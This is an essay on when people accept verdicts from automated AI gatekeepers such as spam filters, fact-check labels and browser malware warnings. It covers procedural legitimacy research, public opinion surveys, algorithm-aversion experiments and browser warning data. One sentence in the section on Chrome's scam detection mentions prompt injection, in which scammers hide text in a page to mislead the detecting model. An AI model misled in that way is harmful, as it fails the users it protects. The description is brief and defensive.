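# Which judgments people accept from an AI gatekeeper, and why

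## What an AI gatekeeper is and what it means to accept its judgment

An AI gatekeeper is an automated system whose judgment affects what reaches a person or what a person may do. Examples include spam filters, browsers that warn of dangerous pages, bank software that stops suspicious payments, social media systems that take down posts, and chatbots that people ask whether a story is true. The system's verdict is its classification of an item or a person, such as "phishing", "false" or "under 18".

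Three messages might arrive in a woman's inbox one morning. The first is a phishing message that imitates her bank and links to a copy of its login page to steal her password. The second is from a political party asking for $25 before midnight. The third is a newsletter with an article blaming a common food additive for a disease, a claim that many doctors dispute. The email filter treats all three in much the same way, by checking the sender, wording and links, computing a score and acting on it, but she probably won't. If the phishing message vanishes, she will be grateful or never think about it. If the party's email vanishes, she may suspect the email company of taking sides. If the word "false" appears above the article, she may wonder why the company gets to judge medical claims.

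Subject matter only partly explains which machine verdicts people accept. The usual view is that people accept verdicts on malware and fraud and reject them on politics and disputed facts. But people whom software wrongly accused of fraud have fought the verdicts, many people accept AI detection of fake news, and users of X ask chatbots for political fact-checks in large numbers. Some of the confusion arises because "accept" can mean several different things, and some because gatekeepers use their verdicts in very different ways.

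### What a gatekeeper can do with a verdict

The actions open to a gatekeeper differ in force, by which is meant roughly how much a person has to do to get past a verdict she thinks is wrong. From weakest to strongest:

| Action | In the inbox | What the owner must do if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when asked | She asks an assistant whether the bank's message is real | Ignore the answer |
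| Label | The word "disputed" appears above the article | Read on |
| Warn | A full-screen notice interrupts her when she clicks the link | Click through it |
| Hide or block | The message goes to the spam folder, or the server refuses it | Notice that something is missing, then find it, if it still exists |
| Report to a third party | The system passes her name to her bank, her employer or the police | Persuade someone else that the verdict was wrong |

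The biggest step is from warning to hiding. Someone who sees a label or a warning can check it against the item. Once the filter hides the item, she loses the evidence she would need to spot a mistake. Reporting goes further still, because people she may never meet then decide the consequences.

The ranking is rough. A warning page with no button to continue is effectively a block, and a spam folder that its owner reads every day does little more than label messages.

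### Three things that go by the name of acceptance

Researchers who write that people "accept" an automated system may mean that people say in surveys that they approve of it. They may instead mean that people go along with its judgments in practice, by heeding a warning, leaving a message in the spam folder, or changing their minds about an article. Or they may mean perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, even when they dislike the result.

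Any of these can occur without the others. A man tells a pollster that he supports AI warnings about dangerous websites, and the same evening he clicks through one because he is in a hurry. His sister thinks the warnings are a nuisance but obeys every one because her employer's browser offers no way past them. A party volunteer finds the fundraising email in her spam folder, disagrees with the verdict, and moves the email back. If asked, though, she would readily say that the email company should run a spam filter.

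Her case is the interesting one, because a gatekeeper that makes millions of decisions will disappoint many people. It matters whether they only complain about the decision or deny that anyone had the right to make it.

### Believing in a right to decide, and having one

Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe a decision-maker has the right to decide, which a survey can measure. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has that right, whatever people believe. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, similarly distinguish a normative sense, which refers to some standard of justification for power, from a descriptive sense, which refers to whether the people under that power accept it.

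People may be content with a gatekeeper's decisions even when it is unclear whether it should be making them. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) describe ad filtering in Google's Chrome browser. In 2017 an industry coalition, with Google among its founders, published standards for unacceptable advertisements. From 2019 Chrome filtered out advertisements that broke those standards for every user, including those who had never installed an ad blocker. The coalition had no formal representation for consumers and no independent review. Users who see fewer irritating advertisements may be content with this, but their satisfaction doesn't settle whether Google, the largest seller of the advertising, should decide which of it is acceptable.

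Gamba and colleagues similarly find that email inboxes got much better at keeping out spam while the organised capacity to challenge how companies govern spam collapsed. This is good evidence that users can become more satisfied while losing the means to object, though it doesn't show how many would have wanted to object.

### Tyler on fair procedure

Most of what researchers know about perceived legitimacy comes from studies of courts and the police. The psychologist Tom Tyler asked why people go along with authorities who rule against them. His answer is procedural fairness, which concerns how an authority reaches a decision, not whether the decision is correct or welcome. In *Procedural Justice and the Courts*, Tyler names four parts of it. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the decision and the sense that the authority considered it. Neutrality means applying the same rules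 to everyone and being open about how they apply. Respect means courtesy and regard for people's rights. Trust is the belief that the decision-maker is sincere and trying to do right by those involved.

His main evidence is a study of 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, 239 of them with a court. The study measured willing acceptance of the decision, rather than mere compliance, and used regression to compare possible causes. For court decisions, the fairness of the procedure had a standardised coefficient of 0.68, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in willingness to accept, with the other factors held constant. The coefficient for the justice of the outcome was 0.20. Whether the outcome had favoured the person mattered little (−0.11).

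These numbers come from people who rated both the hearing and their own willingness to accept the ruling, so someone who could live with the ruling may simply have remembered the hearing more favourably. An Australian study that Tyler describes partly addresses this problem because it followed people over time. Researchers interviewed drunk drivers after their cases and again two years later, then tracked their offences for two more years. Drivers who had found their hearing fairer, and so saw the law as more legitimate, reoffended at about a quarter of the rate of those who saw it as less legitimate.

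It is less clear which part of fairness matters most. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, groups voice and neutrality as fair decision-making, and trust and respect as fair treatment. In the California data, voice (0.55) and neutrality (0.49) had a larger total influence on judgments of fairness than trust (0.30) and respect (0.28). In *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, by contrast, the courts' legitimacy depends most on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned for the public.

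A filter can apply one rule to every sender, and its maker can add a sentence explaining the verdict and an appeal, which lets the affected person ask someone to review and reverse it. Sincere concern is harder to build in. People may look for it in the company behind the filter, and if so, a well-designed procedure would do little to help a company they already distrust.

### Gibson on institutions and single rulings

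The political scientist James Gibson focuses on the institution when he studies legitimacy. He uses a distinction between specific and diffuse support that comes from David Easton, another political scientist. Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution does, whether in one ruling or in its recent record. Diffuse support is loyalty to the institution itself that lasts even when people hate a ruling.

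Surveys measure diffuse support by asking about the institution's existence and powers. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, use six statements from this tradition about the US Supreme Court, none of which is about whether it decided a particular case correctly. One is that it might be better to do away with the Court if it started making many decisions that people disagree with. Others are that its right to decide some kinds of controversial issues should be reduced, and that justices who consistently go against the majority should be removed. The more firmly people disagree with such statements, the more legitimacy they grant the Court.

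Loosely worded questions make this distinction harder to measure. Gibson, Caldeira and Kenyatta Spence (2003), in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, tested the common question about "confidence" in the Court's leaders and found that the answers mixed short-term and long-term judgments. A poll that asks whether people "trust" AI to detect false news probably has the same problem, because the answer could reflect either the last verdict someone saw or a settled view about whether software should judge news at all.

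The Court's 2022 *Dobbs* ruling, which ended the federal right to abortion, illustrates both kinds of support. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, Gibson's data put public disapproval of the ruling at 63%. Gibson (2025), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, tracked the share of people who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court as an institution. That share rose from 31.5% in July 2020 to 45.0% in July 2022, just after the ruling. Even if everyone in the unsupportive group disliked *Dobbs*, about another 18% of the public disliked it but still gave the Court at least one supportive answer.

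But the damage lasted. In February 2023 the unsupportive share was still 40.7%, not significantly different from the previous July. Scholars had generally held that a single unpopular ruling does little to the Court's standing. Davis and Hitt put more weight on accumulated losses. Up to 2016 Democrats and Republicans gave the Court much the same diffuse support. By September 2020 Democrats' support was 0.11 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and by May 2022, after the draft of *Dobbs* leaked, it had fallen by a further 0.13. On this account, the Court loses legitimacy when the same side keeps losing. People might forgive an email filter that misplaces one party's appeal once, but they are less likely to forgive one that seems to do so every election year. A filter also lacks the goodwill that, as Gibson notes, people learn to feel towards courts at an early age.

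Tyler and Gibson have also disagreed directly. In 1989 Gibson concluded from a national survey that views of the Supreme Court's procedures had little effect on compliance. Tyler and Rasinski (1991) reanalysed his data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*. The survey had asked people to imagine a demonstration in their neighbourhood by the political group they most disliked. About 14% said they would be likely to break the law to stop it, and 12% still said so after imagining that the Court had allowed the demonstration. Perceived fairness correlated with the Court's legitimacy at 0.42, and legitimacy correlated with acceptance at 0.15. The product of these correlations gives an expected link between fairness and acceptance of about 0.06, close to the 0.05 in the data. Fair procedure therefore works through legitimacy,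 as Tyler argued, but its effect on what people say they would do is very small, so much of Gibson's doubt remains.

Both theories compete with the simpler theory that people call a decision-maker legitimate when it gives them what they want. Outcome alignment is how closely a decision matches what the person judging it wanted. Pan and colleagues adapted Gibson's questions to Facebook's removal of posts and measured outcome alignment alongside the type of decision-maker.

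### Mistakes and disagreements

Some of the verdicts people reject are wrong. A false positive is a harmless item or innocent person that the gatekeeper flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. A stricter gatekeeper produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of a gatekeeper's flags are correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are phishing. A filter catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 legitimate messages, another 99. The filter is 99% accurate overall, yet half the messages it flags are legitimate. That is tolerable for a spam folder but would not be for a system that reports people to the police.

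Wrongly blocking a message is also harder to notice than wrongly admitting one, because the inbox's owner sees the phishing message that got through but may never learn of the honest one that was blocked. Even when a filter's rules are public, such errors may not be fixed quickly. Anyone can dispute a rule in EasyList, the main list of rules behind many ad blockers, or copy the list and change it, but Gamba and colleagues report that false positives could persist for weeks or months because so few people maintained it. Outsiders can examine and change less when the filter is a company's private software.

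All this assumes that someone can eventually establish which verdicts were mistakes. For the phishing message this is fairly easy, because the login page either belongs to the bank or doesn't. Whether the fundraising email is spam depends partly on whether the recipient asked for the party's emails. The health article raises a different difficulty, which requires distinguishing contested claims from unsettled ones. A claim is contested if sizeable groups disagree about it, whether or not the evidence settles it, and unsettled if the evidence does not yet decide it. The claim that vaccines cause autism is contested, even though the evidence against it is overwhelming. Exactly how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness is unsettled, but hardly anyone outside the field argues about it. Evidence alone can't settle some disputes, such as whether abortion is wrong, because they depend on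 values.

Pan and colleagues measured disagreement over content removal by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a post should come down. They scored disagreement as the standard deviation of the ratings minus the distance of the median from the neutral 3. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the standard deviation is 2 and the median is 3, so the score is 2. If everyone chooses 5, the standard deviation is 0 and the median is 2 away from neutral, so the score is −2. The formula doesn't account for evidence, so a post about vaccines and autism could score near the top of the scale even though the medical question is settled.

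A "false" label on that post might anger half its readers, but it would be correct, so it would not be a false positive. The article on the food additive is harder to judge. If the research is unsettled, a "false" label would overstate what anyone knows now, even if later studies cleared the additive.

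## Which decisions people say AI may make

Polls on AI usually cover whole jobs, such as forecasting the weather or detecting fraud, and seldom cover single verdicts, such as a "false" label on an article about a food additive. They measure approval, not behaviour. The results partly support the usual view. Most Americans would let AI help look for fraud, but most don't want it to help govern. In Switzerland, though, detecting fake news was among the uses of AI that people accepted most, when on the usual view it should rank near the bottom.

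### Ten jobs for AI

In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues at the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how big a role AI should play in ten areas (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% |
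| Searching for fraud in benefit claims | 32% | 38% | 15% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

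74% of respondents would give AI at least a small role in weather forecasting, 70% in finding financial crime, 70% in finding benefit fraud and 61% in identifying suspects. Kennedy and colleagues say people are open to AI for heavy data analysis but reject it in personal matters.

That fits most of the table, but not jury selection. American courts already draw jurors' names at random, often by computer, and 47% still want AI kept out of this impersonal process. The seriousness of a decision doesn't fully explain the answers either. Misidentifying a suspect could put an innocent person in jail, yet only 22% rule AI out there. Perhaps respondents answered the questions about crime and fraud as members of the public whom the search protects, since few expect to be the suspect, but the survey didn't test this.

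Some of the answers differ widely by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% would give AI a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with a high school diploma or less. A majority at every level of education wants AI to have no role in matchmaking.

### What "at least a small role" leaves out

The question about using AI to search for fraud doesn't specify who makes the final decision, how often the software is wrong, or whether the person affected can appeal. A respondent who gives AI a "small role" may have in mind software that picks out unusual benefits claims for inspectors to check first, software that stops payments, or nothing definite.

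Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked 3,488 US adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, people could say that they were open to AI doing it alone, that they were open to AI with a final human review, or that they wanted no AI at all. For translating for a patient, 78% were open to AI, including 52% who wanted a human to review the result and 26% who would let AI work alone. All of them would probably have counted as supporters if they had been asked whether AI should have "at least a small role". Only 5% would let AI decide health insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

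The 46% is surprisingly high next to the 15% who wanted no AI in the search for benefit fraud, since both jobs involve checking people's claims for money. But a search produces a list of suspicious claims, while an insurance decision settles whether someone gets paid. Most American adults can also imagine an insurer refusing their own claim. The two surveys offered different answer options, so some of the 31-point gap may come from wording. Even so, Pew's 70% doesn't show that people would accept software cutting off anyone's benefits.

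*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and reports a similar pattern. People tend to support AI where it seems to add to human abilities, and to be more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgment or threaten rights, as in surveillance. Searching everyone's benefit claims for fraud is a form of surveillance, so we would expect it to be less popular than it is. Either people don't see it as surveillance, or they mind surveillance less when other people are the ones being watched.

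Nearly 60% of the studies in the review relied on surveys. Biały and colleagues warn that researchers often use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably.

### Seven decisions in Switzerland

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, compared several decisions within one survey and did so twice. They questioned 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. The seven decisions were:

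- identifying fake news in a social network
- setting an insurance premium from someone's past claims
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing whom to interview for a job from their CVs
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

People rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable). In both waves, they gave the lowest ratings to prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring. They rated fake news detection and insurance premiums much higher. They also found diagnosis more acceptable than hiring, even though a wrong diagnosis is more likely to kill someone than a wrongly rejected CV.

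A separate question asked for the best way to make each decision. Averaged over all seven, the answers were:

| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

About two-thirds of respondents in 2023 wanted some combination of human and machine. Demand for human control was strongest for prisoner release, ending therapy, hiring and diagnosis, where the share who wanted only a human reached about 40%. It was weaker for financial decisions but rose there too. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a human alone), the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

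Acceptance of AI fell over the same 17 months. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share of "definitely acceptable" answers fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. The drop in average acceptance was statistically significant for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both numbers).

Although 96% of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT, comparing two dates can't separate its effect from everything else that happened in between. Differences between the language regions suggest a more local cause. The share who wanted only a human to decide on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers, who had access to the same chatbots. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news coverage differed between the regions, which is plausible, though they didn't analyse the coverage. The change also varied with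 education. Acceptance of AI diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with only a general education but barely moved among university graduates (2.97 to 2.92).

### Why fake news detection did well

Baumann and colleagues report that around 40% of respondents found AI "entirely acceptable" for detecting fake news. The survey didn't offer that answer, so it is unclear whether the 40% includes people who chose "rather acceptable". Across all seven decisions in 2023, 10.5% of answers were "definitely acceptable" and 21.1% were "rather acceptable", so the figure for fake news is above average on either reading, but less than half.

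Identifying fake news was probably popular partly because of how the researchers described it. They called it "identification of fake news in a social network", without specifying whether the network would then delete the post, label it or do nothing. Most of the other descriptions involve a definite consequence for somebody, such as a refused loan or another year in prison. The term "fake news" also implies that the item is false, so respondents had little reason to think about false positives. Before anyone answered, the researchers also explained what they meant by AI with examples that included systems for moderating social media, which may have made this use seem more ordinary than software that decides on parole.

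A more practical reason is volume. Unlike a parole board, which can discuss each prisoner, human moderators can't read every post on a large social network. People who would prefer a human to check posts may accept AI because the posts would otherwise go unchecked.

People may approve of AI detecting fake news in the abstract but object to particular verdicts. Suppose two neighbours in Bern are about to vote on opposite sides of a referendum on nuclear power. Both can tell a pollster that AI should identify fake news, because each is thinking of what the other shares. The survey would record agreement even though they disagree about what is fake. If the software then flags a post about reactor safety, one of them will probably feel vindicated and the other will want to know who programmed it.

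In Gibson's work on courts, diffuse support has to last even when decisions go against people. The detector had not yet ruled against the Swiss respondents, so their answers may show goodwill towards the idea of a detector without showing how much of that goodwill would remain after a few unwelcome decisions.

However, abstraction alone can't explain why fake news detection ranked above hiring, because all seven questions were abstract. Nobody in the survey had just lost a loan or a job interview to a machine either. Abstraction could explain the ranking only if it raised support for fake news detection more than for the other uses, perhaps because people can take "fake news" to mean whatever they already disbelieve. To test this, researchers would have to show people verdicts on posts they agree with and posts they don't. The Swiss survey is decent evidence that many people would allow such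 a detector to exist, but very weak evidence that they would accept its verdict on something they had shared themselves.

Political orientation had no significant effect on average acceptance across the seven decisions, though people on the left and right could still have differed on fake news.

### Objective and subjective tasks

An older theory explains much of the Swiss ranking. In 2019 Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann argued that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Boston University's summary of their paper, describes objective tasks as involving facts that someone can count or measure, and subjective tasks as open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. Calculating an insurance premium from past claims is mostly objective, while judging whether a prisoner has changed is mostly subjective.

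Psychologists at the time were very interested in algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. In an earlier experiment, people forecast how well business school applicants would do. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they went back to human forecasts, even when those were worse. Castelo and colleagues wanted to know whether this aversion depended on the task.

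In one test, they ran four Facebook advertisements offering either dating or financial advice, from either a human or an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the dating advertisement when the advice came from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice.

They then tried to change how people saw the task. Two more advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm, and one added that studies show objective, quantifiable data to be the best way of choosing whom to date. More people clicked on that one. Both offered the same service, so the extra clicks came from a description that made dating sound more measurable.

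Clicks on advertisements show real behaviour, which most surveys don't. But a click is a small commitment, and some people may have clicked out of curiosity. Facebook's software also chooses which users see which advertisement, so the versions may have reached different audiences. And in every case people were deciding whether to look at advice they could then ignore, and nobody had a post removed.

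If Castelo and colleagues are right about framing, a social network would win more approval for the same software by saying that it "analyses patterns in 40 million posts" than by saying that it "decides which stories are true". The change in wording would raise the software's perceived legitimacy but not its normative legitimacy, because the verdicts would be no more accurate and the company would have no better claim to issue them.

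The theory also helps explain the puzzle about fake news. Whether a story is fake sounds like a yes-or-no question of fact, and a respondent who sees it that way will group it with insurance premiums. A respondent who thinks of the food additive, where the research may be unsettled, has reason to group it differently.

### Tests of algorithm aversion in 2025

More recent experiments cast doubt on whether people have a general dislike of algorithms. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three, each with about 210 participants. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated their preference for a human expert or an algorithm from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers varied the expected profit of each (3% or 21%) and whether the investor kept the final say.

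The average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral 4. People cared mostly about profit. The algorithm's expected profit accounted for about 26% of the variation in answers, and the expert's for 20%. Having the final say accounted for only 1% to 2%. In the second experiment, participants had a real £1 to invest, and the results were similar. The average was 4.09, profit had large effects, and having the final say had no significant effect.

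For dating, by contrast, participants leaned slightly but significantly towards the human matchmaker (3.5), and control mattered more than accuracy. The two matchmakers, one human and one algorithm, were either 75% or 95% accurate. The average rose to 5.55, well on the algorithm's side, when only the algorithm left the final choice to the participant, and fell to 2.22 when only the human did.

The gap between 3% and 21% profit would outweigh most mild preferences. When the expert and the algorithm offered equal profits, people leaned slightly towards the expert. So people may well have a small preference for humans, but they readily give it up for a better result or, in dating, for the final say. This would favour a gatekeeper that uses labels and warnings, which leave the decision to the reader, over one that silently removes content, at least in matters people regard as their own business.

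Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons why someone might mark down an AI's answer. She may think AI is less competent, or she may simply dislike relying on it. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

aversion = w × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH), where w = τq / (τq + τs)

The first bracket is the difference between how able she believes humans and AI to be. The second is the difference between her distaste for using AI and for using humans. The weight w depends on how sure she was beforehand about the quality of the answer (τq) and how clearly the answer reveals its quality (τs). If the two are equal, w is a half. If the answer is nine times as informative as her expectations, w drops to a tenth and her beliefs about AI's ability hardly matter, but her distaste stays the same however good the evidence is.

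This suggests that doubts about an AI gatekeeper's competence should fade for verdicts people can check, such as whether a login page belongs to the bank, and last longer for verdicts on disputed health claims. Dislike of machine judgment itself would appear in both cases.

Antoniou tested the model on 349 people in the UK. Each saw five answers to economic questions and judged whether they were correct, earning £0.50 for every right judgment. All groups saw the same answers, but some participants were told they came from economists, some were told they came from AI chatbots, and a control group was told nothing about the source. One set of questions had clear mathematical solutions, and the other called for judgment about policy or uncertain outcomes. People did not rate the answers attributed to economists significantly higher in either set.

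Antoniou's study could have missed a modest aversion to AI, because each group that compared humans with AI had fewer than 70 people, and for the mathematical questions Antoniou treated any difference smaller than 1.5 points, on a scale from −5 to 5, as negligible. Even the "subjective" questions had one correct answer, which Antoniou's source had validated by 70% agreement among academic economists, so they were very different from questions about faith or abortion.

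Fewer than 40% of the participants rated their trust in algorithms above 50%, yet as a group they didn't mark down the AI's answers. Schaap and colleagues likewise cite research in which people said they preferred human advice but didn't use it more. They argue that many older studies told participants too little about how well the algorithm performed, so participants made low guesses. Polls have the same weakness. Pew didn't tell respondents how good AI is at finding fraud, so some of the "no role" answers may be guesses about quality that a good track record could change.

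I doubt that a track record would change the answers about religion, though.

It is hard to say what would count as a good record of advising people about God. The experiments also put participants in the position of customers choosing a decision-maker, but people whose posts a social network removes or whose payments a bank stops rarely get that choice.

### Trust in the companies

Neither the Pew survey of ten jobs nor the Swiss one specifies whose AI would do the work. This is a serious omission because Americans think poorly of the likely owners. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Key finding* that in November 2026 only 33% of US adults had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about. Johnson (2026) likewise writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion piece in TIME, that most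 American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interests. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic that found distrust of the technology and of the executives promoting it.

The most relevant result for verdicts on news and politics is in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026), which reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much political power. One of these companies would usually run the fake news detector on a social network, so a person could want the detector but strongly object to the company running it. Tyler's findings on trust in judges suggest that people's view of the operator matters. A poll could easily test this by asking half its respondents about "AI" and the other half about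 AI run by a named company.

General opinion of AI is a poor substitute for such a test, partly because it changes so quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. In the same month, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view. The results are compatible, since someone can like a technology and want it to slow down, but neither shows which verdicts people would accept from AI.

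Use doesn't follow opinion closely either. Navigator Research found that more Americans use AI every week than view it favourably. However, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of adults were using chatbots for that purpose. Americans in the Navigator poll hoped AI would be useful for stopping cyberattacks, among other things, a job that mostly falls to the industry whose leaders they distrust.

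## Malware and phishing warnings

Browsers already do part of a gatekeeper's job. Chrome and Firefox check the sites people visit against Google Safe Browsing, a service that lists dangerous pages, and show a warning before opening one. Browser makers can count how many people then turn back, and those counts are better evidence of acceptance in practice than a poll.

### From address to warning

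Suppose a man clicks a link in a text message about an unpaid parcel fee. Chrome used to compare the address only with a list stored on his computer, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. That became too slow. By 2024 most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024), so Chrome began checking addresses against a list on Google's servers as well. The check works like this:

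1. Chrome looks in its temporary memory for addresses it already knows to be safe. If this one is there, the check ends.
2. Otherwise, Chrome converts the address into a hash, a 32-byte code computed from the text of the address, and keeps only the first four bytes. Many different addresses share the same four bytes.
3. Chrome encrypts those bytes and sends them to a server run by another company, Fastly. That server removes the man's IP address, which could identify him, and passes the rest to Google.
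4. Google decrypts the four bytes and returns the full hashes of any dangerous addresses that start with them.
5. Chrome compares these with the full hash of the parcel site. If one matches, a warning fills the page.

Google therefore never learns who is visiting the site, and Fastly can't tell which site it might be. 9to5Google reported that Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts.

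The page loads without waiting for this check. According to *How Safe Browsing Lookup Interacts with Navigation*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, only the older check against the stored list makes the page wait, for up to five seconds. The man may therefore glimpse the parcel site before the warning covers it.

A user can still get past the warning by opening the details and clicking again. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for keeping this option. Without it, a determined user might switch off Safe Browsing altogether and lose its protection on other sites, or might open the page in another browser that doesn't block it. Both reasons concern the user's safety rather than a right to decide for oneself.

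Other software can respond to the same verdicts with varying force. Google's developer guide *Real Time Mode* suggests showing a warning, moving a message to the spam folder or asking the user for extra confirmation.

### Judging pages that nobody has listed

A list can only contain sites that someone has already found. Chrome's optional Enhanced protection also uses machine learning to judge unfamiliar pages, and since May 2025 it has included a small language model that runs on the user's computer. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how Enhanced protection handles pages that falsely claim a computer has a virus and urge its owner to pay for help.

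Certain features of a page, such as an attempt to take control of the keyboard, trigger the check. Chrome then gives the page's contents to the model, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose. Safe Browsing combines these with other information about the site and issues the verdict. If it judges the page a likely scam, Chrome shows the usual full-page warning. People on Standard protection benefit only indirectly, when Google adds newly discovered sites to its lists.

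Running the model on the user's computer is faster, and it also lets the model check the same page the user sees. This matters because some scam sites show a harmless page to Google's automated visitors and the real one to everybody else.

The warning still looks the same to the user, but deciding what a page is for takes interpretation, whereas looking up its address only requires matching codes. A legitimate repair company with an alarming website could resemble a scam, and Bawa and colleagues give no false alarm rate. They also mention work on prompt injection, in which a scammer hides text in a page to mislead the model.

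Google has since extended this approach. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections*, reports that Chrome now also uses Gemini models on Google's servers and detects ClickFix attacks, which trick people into running harmful commands on their own computers. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, scam detection on Android phones covers text messages in more than 20 countries and, for users who turn it on, suspicious phone calls. It never applies to calls with the user's contacts.

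### How often people click through

Security experts used to assume that people ignored warnings. In a 2006 laboratory study, 15 of 22 participants quickly dismissed one without reading it. But people in a laboratory may feel safe or want to finish the task, so Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured what people did at home and at work. They collected data on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The share of warnings that people clicked through was:

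| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the real site. An attacker may have intercepted the connection, but often the site's owner has set something up badly or let a certificate expire. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, and people heeded them far more often than certificate warnings.

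But reliability can't explain why Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Part of the gap arose because Firefox could remember that someone had accepted a site, while Chrome warned them on every visit. Someone who turned back from one badly configured site but visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they would probably have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

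The data came only from people who had agreed to share it, and it doesn't show why they clicked. Some people don't read the warning, and others read it and decide it is wrong.

People are more likely to click through a malware warning when they know the site. Almuhimedi and colleagues studied almost 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings in early 2014. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. In a separate survey, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can infect a reputable site for a few days.

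People may also be more likely to heed a warning when others confirm it. In February 2013, Chrome began showing warnings on YouTube and ABC News after attackers compromised an advertising network. The click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%, although the theory that people trust familiar sites would predict a sharp rise. News outlets had reported the problem and told readers to heed the warnings, and social media posts confirmed that many others were seeing them. This outside confirmation plausibly caused the fall, though one episode can't prove it. The episode suggests that people give a browser's verdict more weight when someone other than the browser's maker backs it up.

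The most detailed public figures for malware and phishing warnings still date from those years. Later work has mostly tried to improve the warnings. A new design for Chrome's certificate warning, with visual cues steering people towards the safe option, raised the share who turned back from 37% to 62%. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 people at the moment they met a real warning. People's reasons for continuing varied with the situation, and no single failing, such as clicking out of habit, explained most of them.

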